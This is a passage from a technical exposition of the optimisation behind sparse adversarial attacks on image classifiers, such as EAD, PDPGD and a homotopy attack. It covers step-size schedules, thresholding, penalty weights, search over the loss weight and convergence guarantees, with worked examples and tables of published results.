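This step size is the inverse of the average curvature along the last move. On a quadratic, it lies between the inverse of the largest curvature and the inverse of the smallest. Suppose two pixels have curvatures of 1 and 10, so that 1/L is 0.1. If the last move changed both by 0.1, the formula gives α = 0.18. If it changed the first by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01, the formula gives α = 0.92. Such steps can cover flat stretches quickly, but they can also raise the objective for a while. Implementations therefore usually add a check that allows some increase, for example by comparing the new objective with the largest of the last few values.

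The attack loss on a neural network often has too little curvature for this formula to give a useful step size. If two iterates lie in the same linear piece of the network and on the same side of the hinge, the attack loss has the same gradient at both. In EAD's objective, only the squared term would then contribute, giving α = 0.5, fifty times EAD's starting step. Without the squared term, the formula would divide by zero. Where the loss curves downwards, the result can be negative. An attack using this formula would therefore need upper and lower limits on α, and choosing them requires some of the tuning that the formula was meant to remove.

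### Schedules and normalised gradients

EAD instead starts with a step size of 0.01 and decreases it on a fixed schedule, regardless of the curvature. The large early steps are meant to cover most of the distance, and the smaller later ones to reduce jumping around the boundary.

Chen and colleagues describe the schedule only as a "square-root decay factor in k", where k is the iteration number, and two formulas fit that description. With K for the total number of iterations, the step could be 0.01 · √(1 − k/K), which stays large for most of the run and drops steeply at the end. It could also be 0.01/√(k + 1), which halves by the fourth iteration. The first formula is more likely, because both third-party versions use it and the original code runs on TensorFlow, whose documentation for *polynomial decay* gives the same formula with a square root as its example. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019)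 use the second formula in the code for *Structured Adversarial Attack*, a related attack that shrinks groups of neighbouring pixels together.

Matyasko and Chau reduce the step exponentially to a hundredth of its starting value over 500 iterations, halving it about every 75. They pick the best starting value from 1, 0.1 and 0.01 using runs with one random start. Other attacks change the step in response to progress. Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then moves the result back to the nearest point within a size budget. Croce and Hein (2021) propose an adaptive version in *Mind the Box* and report that it is highly effective even with few iterations.

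The size of the gradient varies with the image, the network and c, and none of these schedules accounts for it. Normalising the gradient, by dividing it by its length before multiplying by α, makes every gradient step cover a distance of α in image space, whatever the scale of the objective. But the steps then no longer shrink as the gradient does, so decaying α matters more. The code must also handle a gradient of zero, which the hinge produces whenever the attack has succeeded and there is no squared term.

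Normalising the gradient changes the true step size to α/‖∇g‖₂, so the soft threshold should change to αλ/‖∇g‖₂. If the threshold stays at αλ, a pixel value leaves zero only if its gradient component exceeds λ‖∇g‖₂ in magnitude. No more than 1/λ² values can meet that condition at once, so with λ = 0.1 at most 100 can leave zero in any iteration. This limit might be useful, but the method no longer minimises the original objective.

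### Proximal Adam

Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner use, gives each value its own step. It keeps running averages of each value's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Matyasko and Chau found that Adam gave the smallest perturbations in their experiments with the plain-gradient version of their attack. For the version with shrinkage, they use Proximal Adam, which combines Adam with a proximal operator.

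If vᵢ is the running average of the squared gradient for value i, the step size for that value is αᵢ = α/√vᵢ (implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Soft thresholding can still be derived the same way, because the problem splits into one small minimisation per value. Each minimisation now has its own quadratic term, so each value has its own threshold, αᵢλ.

In the four-pixel example the gradient is constant until the label flips, so Adam moves every pixel by the same amount, however effective it is. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1.5:

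| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the margin per unit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adam's move | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Scaled threshold αᵢλ | 0.00375 | 0.0075 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Net growth with scaled threshold | 0.00625 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| Net growth with a threshold of 0.005 for all | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Soft thresholding chooses pixels by the differences between their slopes. Adam removes those differences, so the thresholds have to restore them. Scaled thresholds do this, and the same two pixels change as under plain soft thresholding. If all four pixels share one threshold, they all grow at the same rate when it is below 0.01 and are all blocked when it is above.

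### What the best attacks have in common

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compare attacks and observe that nearly all of the top-ranked ones normalise the gradient or apply a linear projection to it, so the step length does not depend on the gradient's size. The best attacks also usually vary the step, for example by lowering it along a cosine curve or cutting it when progress stops. None of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step, which Cinà and colleagues take as confirmation that reducing the step leads to better solutions.

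That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across attacks that also differ in their losses and in how they control the size of the perturbation. An ablation would change only the step rule within one attack. A decaying step is not enough for a top ranking, since EAD uses one and came fifth among the ℓ1 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adam and momentum appear only occasionally among the best performers, so the ranking is also weak evidence for Proximal Adam.

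### How EAD's decaying step strengthens its penalty

In EAD, a decaying step size also changes the optimization problem, because the threshold stays at β. In their optimality proof, Chen and colleagues derive the shrinkage from a proximal operator with weight β and no step size, then apply it after a gradient step of size αₖ. The operator matches the gradient step only if αₖ is 1.

The published equations are enough to calculate the effect. Suppose that EAD, with its step held at α, has come to rest with some pixel above its original value and below 1. The gradient step and the shrinkage must then cancel, so

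−α · (slope of g) − β = 0, which means that the slope is −β/α.

For a pixel below its original value, the slope is +β/α. A correct proximal step with penalty weight λ stops moving the pixel where the slope has size λ, so EAD applies a penalty weight of β/α rather than β. Momentum doesn't change this, because it vanishes once the image stops changing. Each shrinkage is a correct proximal step for an objective with ℓ1 weight β/αₖ, which rises as the step size αₖ falls.

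With Chen and colleagues' usual settings, β = 0.001 and 1,000 iterations, the two readings of the schedule give:

| Iteration k | α = 0.01√(1 − k/K) | Penalty β/α | α = 0.01/√(k + 1) | Penalty β/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0095 | 0.11 | 0.0010 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.0071 | 0.14 | 0.00045 | 2.2 |
| 750 | 0.0050 | 0.20 | 0.00036 | 2.7 |
| 990 | 0.0010 | 1.0 | 0.00032 | 3.1 |
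| 999 | 0.00032 | 3.2 | 0.00032 | 3.2 |

By the last iteration, the penalty has grown about thirtyfold. Under the more likely schedule, most of that growth comes very late. Suppose the attack loss, including the factor c, has a constant gradient of magnitude 1 at one pixel. The squared ℓ2 term has an opposing gradient of twice the pixel's change, so the change settles at (1 − β/α)/2. This value is 0.45 at the start, 0.40 at iteration 750 and zero by iteration 990. But each shrinkage removes only 0.001, so without momentum the last ten iterations can remove at most 0.01. The late rise in the penalty would therefore remove tiny changes and leave large ones mostly intact. Under the other schedule, the settling value for the same pixel would reach zero after a tenth of the run, leaving 900 iterations to erase the change.

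The growing penalty may be useful, since a weak penalty early on makes it easier to reach the wrong label and a stronger one can then remove unnecessary changes. The search over c can also compensate, because a larger c increases the attack loss's gradient at every pixel. The drawback is that β alone doesn't determine the penalty. The default settings in torchattacks are β = 0.001 and 100 iterations, which take the penalty from 0.1 to 1. Araujo's defaults are β = 0.01 and 10,000 iterations, which take it from 1 to 100. Changing only the number of iterations or the starting step also changes the penalty, so two runs with the same β may be minimizing different objectives.

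Shrinking by αₖλ fixes this. With λ = 0.1, the initial threshold is 0.001, as in EAD, and the penalty stays constant for the whole run. Both torchattacks and Araujo's version update the step size after the gradient step but before the shrinkage, so the corrected threshold has to use the old step size. With the updated one, the threshold in the last iteration would be zero, and every tiny change would remain in the final image.

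## How strong should the sparsity penalty be?

An attack changes many more pixels than it needs to if the penalty weight λ is too low, and none if it is too high. The useful range differs from image to image, so most attacks adjust the balance between loss and penalty automatically.

### The weight at which nothing moves

Whatever the step size, soft thresholding lets a value leave zero only if the slope of the smooth part of the objective is larger than λ in size. At the original image, that slope comes from the attack loss f alone, so a value changes only if

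c · |slope of f| > λ.

When λ is at least c times the steepest slope at x₀, no value meets this condition. Finding this critical weight takes only one gradient computation, at the original image. In the four-pixel example, where c = 1 and the slopes are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the critical weight is 4.

With its default settings, EAD does not meet this condition at first. Its effective penalty weight is β/α, as the previous section showed, which is 0.1 for β = 0.001 and α = 0.01. The loss weight c starts at 0.001, so a value changes only if the slope of f there is above 100. Slopes that steep are unlikely. Without an ℓ1 penalty, the perturbations that Chen and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 have an average Euclidean length of 0.39. If such a perturbation follows the gradient and closes a margin of 10 at a constant rate, the gradient has a length of about 26, and no single slope can exceed that. The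 search therefore has to raise c before any value changes. The slope required falls to 10 at c = 0.01, 1 at c = 0.1 and 0.1 at c = 1.

If the first iteration changes no pixels, no later iteration will either, because the image is still the original, so the gradient is the same and the momentum is zero. EAD's falling step size makes it even harder for a pixel to change, and its remaining 999 iterations recompute the same gradient. The torchattacks version checks ten times per run whether the objective has fallen and stops if it has not, so a run with no changes ends after 11 of its 100 iterations. But it sums the objective over all the images in a batch, so one image that is still improving keeps the unchanged ones running.

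### What a stronger penalty does to four pixels

Below the critical weight, λ decides which pixels take part and how fast they change. The next table reruns the four-pixel example up to the first flip of the label, again with c = 1, α = 0.01, a starting margin of 0.98 and no ℓ2 term:

| λ | Iterations to the first flip | Pixels changed | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3 | 0.333 |
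| 1.5 | 9 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3.9 | 246 | 1 | 0.246 |
| 4 or more | never | 0 | none |

A pixel drops out of the perturbation when λ reaches its slope. Once λ reaches 2, only pixel 1 is left, so a stronger penalty can't make the perturbation sparser. It only shortens the steps, which reduces the overshoot past the boundary but takes far more iterations. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.245. Setting λ to half its critical value gives almost the same result as setting it to 97% of that value, in a nineteenth of the time.

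The differences in the table come from stopping at the first flip. For every λ between 0 and 4, the objective has the same minimum, with pixel 1 changed by 0.245 and the others unchanged. A longer run with a weak penalty can therefore still reach this minimum, and the run with λ = 1.5 did so at iteration 18, when it flipped the label by changing only pixel 1. In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so changing unnecessary pixels early may lead to a different and worse perturbation.

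Without an ℓ2 term, only the ratio λ/c affects the minimum, because doubling both weights just doubles the objective. A search over c would then make the choice of λ irrelevant, apart from its effect on the path. EAD's objective has a third term, the squared ℓ2 size, whose weight is fixed at 1, so λ also decides how much Euclidean length the attack will accept in exchange for a smaller ℓ1 size. The exact solutions for the same four pixels show the exchange:

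| λ | Pixels changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Smallest c that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.346 | 0.213 | 0.184 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.293 | 0.218 | 0.203 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.264 | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.87 |

As λ rises, the perturbation concentrates in the most effective pixel. Its ℓ1 norm falls, while its Euclidean norm and its largest change to any single pixel rise. Once λ is above 0.49, raising it further leaves the perturbation the same and only increases the required c. An attack that searches for c can therefore still work with a λ that is somewhat too high, but the search takes longer.

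### EAD's results for different values of β

Chen and colleagues ran EAD with eight values of β between 0.00001 and 0.05. These are the average sizes on CIFAR-10, for 1,000 images with randomly chosen target labels, when EAD returns the successful image with the smallest ℓ1 size:

| β | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.03 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 8.52 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 7.70 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
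| 0.0005 | 6.41 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 6.13 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.005 | 5.15 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 5.28 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 6.57 | 1.23 | 0.57 |

As β rises to 0.005, the ℓ1 size halves, the Euclidean length doubles, and the largest single change grows sevenfold, the same pattern as in the four-pixel example. The success rate stays at 100% throughout because the search raises c whenever a stronger penalty blocks the attack. Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001 for their other experiments because it gives a much smaller ℓ1 size than β = 0, with a fairly similar Euclidean length and largest single change.

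The ℓ1 size rises again once β exceeds 0.005, which the four-pixel example does not predict. At β = 0.05 it is 27% above its lowest value, and the perturbation is larger by the other two measures too. The ℓ1 size increases most for difficult targets, going from 7.98 to 12.81 for the hardest of the nine wrong labels but only from 2.22 to 2.31 for the easiest. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to excessive shrinking and thresholding.

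The size of the threshold probably explains much of this. EAD subtracts the full β from every change in every iteration, and 0.05 is about as large as the largest change that an average CIFAR-10 image needs under a weak penalty. One shrinkage can therefore erase a change, and the gradient step has to be larger than 0.05 to restore it. The search then moves in jumps as large as the changes themselves. On MNIST, the largest change is at least 0.5, so the same threshold removes at most a tenth of it. The average ℓ1 size levels off instead of rising (11.99 at β = 0.005, 11.69 at 0.01 and 11.59 at 0.05). A threshold of αλ would avoid the problem, because a smaller step size would make the jumps smaller without weakening the penalty.

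### Binary search over the loss weight

EAD keeps β fixed and searches for c separately for each image. The torchattacks code gives the complete rule for the nine runs:

1. Run the whole attack with the current c.
2. If it succeeded, record c as an upper bound. If it failed, record c as a lower bound.
3. If no run has succeeded yet, multiply c by ten. Otherwise, set c halfway between the two bounds.

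Suppose an image needs a c of at least 0.3. The attack fails at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and succeeds at 1. It then succeeds at 0.55 and 0.325 and fails at 0.213, 0.269 and 0.297. After these nine runs, the lowest successful c is 0.325, about 8% more than necessary. If an image needs a c of at least 20,000, the first eight runs fail and the ninth succeeds at 100,000, which leaves no runs to find a lower value.

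The rule assumes that the attack succeeds at every c above some critical value. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because a large c can send the search in a poor direction or make it overshoot. EAD reduces the effect of these failures by returning the best successful image from all nine runs.

The main drawback is the 9,000 gradient computations per image, many of them in early runs that achieve nothing. The shortcut in IBM's instructions, a single run with a large c, avoids those runs but can reduce sparsity, as the four-pixel example shows. With λ = 1.5 and c = 100, the first gradient step pushes pixels 1, 2 and 3 to 1 and pixel 4 almost as far. This flips the label and makes the gradient of the hinge loss zero, so each later iteration only subtracts 0.015 from every change. The smallest successful perturbation found as the changes shrink alters all four pixels and has an ℓ1 size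 of 0.545, larger than the 0.375 from gradient descent with no penalty. Shrinkage takes the same amount from every pixel, so it can't restore the differences in effectiveness that the oversized first step erased.

### Adjusting the weight during the run

Matyasko and Chau object to binary search because it has to solve a complete optimisation problem for each candidate weight. Their attack, PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent), changes the weight after every iteration of a single run. They describe it as a game in which one player chooses the perturbation to minimise a weighted sum of its size and the attack loss. The other player chooses the weights, and puts more weight on the loss while the label has not flipped.

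The algorithm keeps two positive weights that add up to 1, one for the size of the perturbation and one for the attack loss. The first divided by the second gives the penalty weight λ. Each iteration then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at the current perturbation.
2. Take a gradient step, shrink the result with a threshold of αλ, and clip it to the valid range.
3. Check the label. If it has not flipped, raise the loss weight, which lowers λ. If it has flipped, lower the loss weight, which raises λ.
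4. If the label has flipped and the perturbation is the smallest success so far, save it.

Step 3 checks the label rather than the attack loss. The gradient step needs a smooth loss, but the weight update depends only on whether the attack has succeeded. Matyasko and Chau update the weights by multiplication, which keeps them positive and lets them cover several orders of magnitude quickly. They also smooth the weights with a moving average and reduce the adjustment rate to a tenth of its starting value over the run.

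A simplified version of the four-pixel example, with the hinge loss, plain gradient steps, c = 1 and α = 0.01, shows the effect. The penalty weight λ starts at 5, above the critical value. After each iteration, the algorithm multiplies λ by 0.9 if the label has not flipped and divides it by 0.9 if it has. No pixel changes in the first three iterations. Pixel 1 starts to change at the fourth, when λ is 3.6, and pixel 2 at the tenth, when λ is 1.9. The label flips at iteration 16 with changes of 0.248 and 0.039. λ then goes up and down between 1.1 and 1.5, and the change to pixel 2 shrinks overall. At iteration 25, a change of 0.252 to pixel 1 alone flips the label. A fixed λ of 3 gives nearly the same result in the same number of iterations, but the attacker has to know beforehand that 3 is a good choice.

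Adapting the penalty weight λ matters even more with the logistic loss that Matyasko and Chau use. The hinge loss has no gradient after the label flips, so the penalty alone shrinks the perturbation. The logistic loss still has a gradient, which would push the perturbation far beyond the boundary if λ were fixed well below the critical weight. Raising λ after the flip brings the perturbation back toward the boundary.

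One run takes 500 iterations, each with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Matyasko and Chau do several runs from random starting perturbations, then spend another 500 iterations refining the best result. Ten starts therefore need about 5,500 gradient computations. They compared this with EAD on three networks per dataset: one with ordinary training, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one trained against ℓ2 attacks. EAD had nine runs of 10,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and nine of 1,000 on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. The table gives the average ℓ1 size of the perturbations and the time for 1,000 images:

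| | CIFAR-10, PDPGD (10 starts) | CIFAR-10, EAD | Restricted ImageNet, PDPGD (1 start) | Restricted ImageNet, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.67 | 2.90 | 15.65 | 15.61 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 5.38 | 5.63 | 53.14 | 40.42 |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 7.50 | 7.79 | 169.74 | 166.27 |
| Time in seconds | 1,316 | 16,222 | 5,644 | 46,762 |

On CIFAR-10, PDPGD finds perturbations 4% to 8% smaller than EAD's in a twelfth of the time. On Restricted ImageNet, PDPGD with a single start is about eight times faster than EAD and matches it on two of the three networks, but not on the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On that network, using ten starts reduces the perturbation size from 53.14 to 47.87, which is still larger than EAD's.

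The saving in time is convincing, since EAD spends most of its iterations on weights that it later discards. The difference in perturbation size is harder to interpret, because PDPGD also has a different loss, Proximal Adam and random starts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the adaptive weight. Matyasko and Chau also ran EAD with β = 0.05, a value at which Chen and colleagues' ℓ1 sizes on CIFAR-10 had already started to rise. Matyasko and Chau's attacks were untargeted, so the closest comparison is with Chen and colleagues' results for the easiest target. In those results, β = 0.05 made the perturbations only about 5% larger than the best β did, but that is more than half of the gap between EAD and PDPGD on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

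A primal-dual attack can use a fixed penalty weight. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise the largest single change with a weight they set before the run, and compare settings from 0.1 to 5.0 by hand.

### Continuation

Continuation, or homotopy, also lowers the penalty during the search, but in planned stages. It starts at the critical weight, where the solution is known to be zero. It then lowers λ a little, solves the new problem starting from the previous solution, and repeats until the label flips. The previous solution is sparse and already close to the new one, so each stage should need few iterations and add few pixels.

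Suppose pixel 1 in the four-pixel example starts at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1. At λ = 3, it reaches its limit after ten iterations. The margin is then 0.58, and no other pixel moves because the next largest slope is 2, which is below λ. A second stage with λ = 1.5 lets pixel 2 change, and after 59 more iterations the label flips, with pixel 1 changed by 0.1 and pixel 2 by 0.295. Pixels 3 and 4 never change. Starting with λ = 0.75 would have changed pixel 3 as well, and keeping λ at 3 would have failed. With continuation, the attacker finds a suitable λ without knowing in advance that pixel 1 will reach its limit.

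The torchattacks version of EAD does something similar, perhaps unintentionally. It sets the image to the original only once, before the first of its nine runs, so each later run starts from the previous run's last image. While the attack keeps failing, c increases tenfold each time, which has the same effect as lowering λ. After the first success, however, the search often tries a smaller c from an image that a larger c has already changed in many places, which is the opposite of continuation.

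Other parameters can also be adjusted during the run. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the ℓ∞ norm with a smooth approximation. Increasing one parameter makes this approximation more accurate but slower to optimise, so the attack can start with a small value and increase it during the run.

### The homotopy attack

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) presents an attack based on continuation. It penalises the number of changed values (an ℓ0 penalty) with weight λ, and limits each change to ε = 0.05 so that the result is hard to see. With this penalty, the proximal step becomes a form of hard thresholding, which keeps large changes at full size and deletes small ones. The attack also uses momentum, with a check that rejects harmful extrapolations, and a backtracking line search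 that starts from the Barzilai–Borwein step.

The first task is to find the starting weight. With an ℓ0 penalty the step size does not cancel from the condition for movement, so the steepest slope alone doesn't give the critical λ. Zhu and colleagues find it by trial. They raise λ in coarse steps until one iteration from zero changes nothing, then lower it in finer steps until one iteration changes something. They multiply the result by a constant to favour sparsity at the start. The attack then repeats these steps until the label flips:

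1. Run the proximal gradient method with the current λ, starting from the last perturbation.
2. After each iteration within this run, keep only the r + v largest changes and set the rest to zero, where r is the number of changed values at the start of the stage and v is a fixed allowance for new ones.
3. If the label has not flipped, compare the average size of the changes with ε. If it is well below ε, reduce the allowance v for the next stage and run gradient descent on the values that have already changed, with almost all the weight on the attack loss.
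4. Lower λ by a constant factor.

Step 2 has a cap because, with an ℓ0 penalty, lowering λ slightly may let the attack change hundreds more values at once. A non-convex loss may then keep the search at a dense perturbation. If the average change is far below the limit, the attack could still change its current values much more, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that it is stuck in a poor local minimum. The extra gradient descent in step 3 pushes those values further before the attack adds new ones.

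Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with nine target labels for each. The CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional layers and an accuracy of 80%, and the ImageNet network is Inception-v3. They compared three earlier attacks. GreedyFool adds values with large gradients and then removes the unnecessary ones. SAPF treats the choice of values and the size of their changes as separate variables. StrAttack is the group-shrinkage attack of Xu, Liu and colleagues. All four reached the target label every time, with these averages over the nine targets:

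| | Changed values, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Time (s), CIFAR-10 | Changed values, ImageNet | ℓ1, ImageNet | Time (s), ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy attack | 165 | 7.96 | 22.6 | 2,706 | 111.7 | 517 |
| GreedyFool | 289 | 10.04 | 0.4 | 10,837 | 290.8 | 71 |
| SAPF | 518 | 7.49 | 100 | 54,743 | 117.5 | 1,590 |
| StrAttack | 546 | 8.27 | 143 | 55,410 | 136.3 | 2,243 |

In targeted attacks, the homotopy attack changes 42.91% fewer values than GreedyFool on CIFAR-10 and 75.03% fewer on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks, the reductions are 37.93% and 65.69%. On a stronger CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy, the reduction is 62.87% for targeted attacks and 61.46% for untargeted ones. Each pixel counts as three values, one per colour, so 165 values are about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

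GreedyFool is the fairest comparison for the homotopy attack because it enforces the same limit of 0.05 on each change. SAPF and StrAttack have no such limit, so Zhu and colleagues tuned them until their average largest change was close to 0.05. This tuning probably made both attacks change more values than they otherwise would. The homotopy attack is faster than SAPF and StrAttack, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to avoiding repeated runs with different weights, but it takes about 50 times as long as GreedyFool on CIFAR-10.

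The CIFAR-10 results also show that ℓ1 size can be a poor predictor of the number of changed values. SAPF has a smaller ℓ1 size than the homotopy attack but changes three times as many values. The homotopy attack changes each value it touches by 0.048 on average, which is almost the maximum. Zhu and colleagues suggest that replacing ℓ0 with ℓ1 may therefore not be the best choice for sparse attacks. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because none of the attacks compared applies soft thresholding to individual values as EAD does.

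An ablation separates continuation from the additions in steps 2 and 3. Zhu and colleagues compared the full attack with a version that keeps the decreasing λ but drops the cap and the extra gradient descent, and with one that uses the same proximal method but finds λ by binary search. The average numbers of changed values were:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search over λ | 283 | 13,582 |
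| Decreasing λ only | 223 | 16,343 |
| Full homotopy attack | 168 | 2,889 |

On CIFAR-10, continuation alone reduces the count by 21% compared with binary search. On ImageNet it increases the count by 20%, and the result is worse than GreedyFool's 10,837. Nearly all of the advantage on ImageNet must therefore come from the cap, the extra gradient descent or both. The ablation removes them together, so its results don't separate their effects. They also don't show how well continuation would work with an ℓ1 penalty. The cap might be less important in that case, because soft thresholding lets each value grow from zero. Hard thresholding admits new values only at or above a minimum size, so many can enter with large changes at once.

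## Does the iteration converge, and to what?

On a smooth convex loss, iterative soft thresholding approaches the minimum value of the objective at a known rate. The attack loss on a neural network is not convex and usually not smooth, so only much weaker results hold. They show that the search settles near perturbations that no small change improves to first order, and they require the step size to decrease in a particular way.

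### Smooth convex losses

Let F(δ) = g(δ) + λ‖δ‖₁ be the whole objective, F* its minimum, δ* a perturbation that attains it, and D the Euclidean distance from the starting perturbation to δ*. If g is convex, its gradient has Lipschitz constant L, and the step size is 1/L, then ISTA satisfies

F(δₖ) − F* ≤ LD²/(2k).

The proof rests on one inequality, which holds at every iteration:

F(δₖ₊₁) − F* ≤ (L/2)(‖δₖ − δ*‖₂² − ‖δₖ₊₁ − δ*‖₂²).

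As long as the objective is above its minimum, each iteration therefore brings the perturbation closer to δ*. Summing the inequalities over k iterations cancels every distance except the first and last, so the k gaps on the left sum to at most LD²/2. The objective never rises, so the last gap is the smallest and is at most LD²/(2k).

For FISTA, Beck and Teboulle proved the same bound with tₖ² in place of k, where tₖ is the number that sets the momentum. Since tₖ is at least (k + 1)/2, the gap is at most 2LD²/(k + 1)². They showed that 2tₖ²/L times the gap, plus the squared distance from an extrapolated point to δ*, never increases, so the gap has to fall as tₖ² grows.

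An attack on CIFAR-10 might have D = 0.4, a typical perturbation length, and L = 100, the largest value for which EAD's starting step of 0.01 satisfies the 1/L rule. ISTA then needs 8,000 iterations to guarantee a gap of 0.001, while FISTA needs 178. No method that uses only gradients can improve on the 1/k² rate by more than a constant factor across all smooth convex problems with many unknowns.

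FISTA's objective can rise from one iteration to the next, even on a convex problem. With the loss ½(δ − 0.3)² and λ = 0.1, the penalized objective is smallest at δ = 0.2. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, ISTA reaches 0.137 after 11 iterations. FISTA, with EAD's momentum factors, reaches 0.197 after 11 iterations, but then overshoots the minimum and raises the objective, reaching 0.212 by iteration 15 before turning back.

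Convergence is faster still if g is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Nutini, Schmidt and Hare (2017) show in *"Active-set complexity" of proximal gradient* that each iteration of ISTA with a fixed step size α below 2/L then multiplies the distance to the solution by at most the larger of |1 − αL| and |1 − αμ|. EAD's squared ℓ2 term has a curvature of 2, so if the attack loss were convex and L were 100, a step of 0.01 without momentum would halve the distance about every 34 iterations.

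### Smooth losses that are not convex

Without convexity, the distance to δ* may grow, so the proof has to rely on the objective alone. If the gradient of g has Lipschitz constant L and α is below 2/L, each iteration lowers F by at least

(1/α − L/2)‖δₖ₊₁ − δₖ‖₂².

The attack objective is bounded below, because the hinge loss is at least −κ, the logistic loss is positive and the size of the perturbation cannot be negative. The total decrease is therefore finite, and so is the sum of the squared step lengths, so the steps shrink to zero. Because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the sequence also has at least one limit point, a perturbation it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. Every limit point is stationary, meaning that the iteration would leave it unchanged.

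The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. Suppose the margin starts at 10, with c = 1, κ = 0, L = 100 and α = 0.01. The squared step lengths then sum to at most 0.2, so at least one of the first 1,000 steps has length 0.014 or less. Dividing a step by α gives the gradient mapping, the usual measure of how far a point is from being stationary. Its size is therefore only guaranteed to fall to 1.4 at some point in those 1,000 steps, while EAD's default penalty weight starts at 0.1.

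The iterates can fail to converge even when the steps shrink to zero. On some smooth functions with a spiral valley, gradient descent circles forever in ever smaller steps. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property rules this out. A function F has the property at a stationary point with value F̄ if there is an increasing concave function φ, with φ(0) = 0, such that φ(F − F̄) has slope at least 1 at every nearby point where F is slightly above F̄. For F = δ², the square root works because it turns the parabola, which is flat near its minimum, into |δ|, which has slope 1 on both sides.

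Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter (2013) proved that under this property the whole sequence converges to one stationary point if it stays bounded and α stays below 1/L. Near a limit point, each step lowers φ(F − F̄) by an amount comparable to the step's length. Since φ(F − F̄) cannot fall below zero, the total length of the steps is finite, so the iterates converge. Many functions have this property, including those built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. The speed of convergence depends on the shape of φ, which is unknown for any particular network and image.

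### Momentum needs a check

These proofs require the objective to decrease at every iteration, which plain momentum does not guarantee. FISTA computes its step from an extrapolated point, where the objective may be much higher than at the current image. If the function is convex, the objective eventually comes back down, but if it is non-convex, the iterates may have moved into the basin of a worse local minimum.

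Li and Lin (2015) restored the guarantee with a monitored step. In the simplest version, each iteration computes an accelerated candidate from the extrapolated point and a plain one from the current perturbation. It keeps whichever has the lower objective, so the result is never worse than the plain step, and the convergence proof relies on this. Every limit point is then stationary for a smooth non-convex loss, and the 1/k² rate still holds if the loss is convex. A non-monotone version saves computation by first comparing the accelerated candidate's objective with a weighted average of past objective values, and computes the plain candidate only if the accelerated one fails this test.

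Zhu and colleagues use the non-monotone version in their homotopy attack and cite a theorem that it converges to a critical point. The theorem does not cover the attack as they run it. It assumes a Lipschitz gradient, but their ImageNet network, Inception-v3, uses rectified linear units, which make the gradient discontinuous. The attack also deletes all but the largest changes after each iteration, which can raise the objective again. EAD has no check of any kind, so neither the convex nor the non-convex theorem applies to it, even on a smooth network.

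### Networks with kinks

With rectified linear units or the hinge, there is no finite L, so the proofs above fail at the first step. The best available result is in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018). The graph of a tame function splits into smooth pieces that fit together in a regular pattern, with only finitely many pieces in any bounded region. Sums and compositions of the usual building blocks are also tame, so the class includes networks made from rectified linear units, exponentials, logarithms and hinges.

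One of their results covers a tame loss plus a tame penalty over a closed set, such as an attack loss plus an ℓ1 penalty over the box of valid images. If the proximal method uses step sizes αₖ whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, the objective values converge and every limit point is stationary.

The proof uses the fact that, as the steps shrink, the iterates follow a continuous curve that always moves in a direction of descent. On a tame function, the objective falls strictly along such a curve unless it starts at a stationary point. The iterates therefore cannot keep returning to a non-stationary point, because each visit would lower the objective by a fixed amount. They may still not converge to a single image. *Stochastic proximal subgradient descent oscillates in the vicinity of its accumulation set* (2021) concerns this movement around the limit points.

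The infinite sum lets the search travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares keeps random errors in the gradient from piling up. Common schedules compare as follows:

| Step size at iteration k | Infinite sum | Finite sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | yes | no |
| 0.01/√(k + 1) | yes | no |
| 0.01/(k + 1)^0.6 | yes | yes |
| 0.01/(k + 1) | yes | yes |
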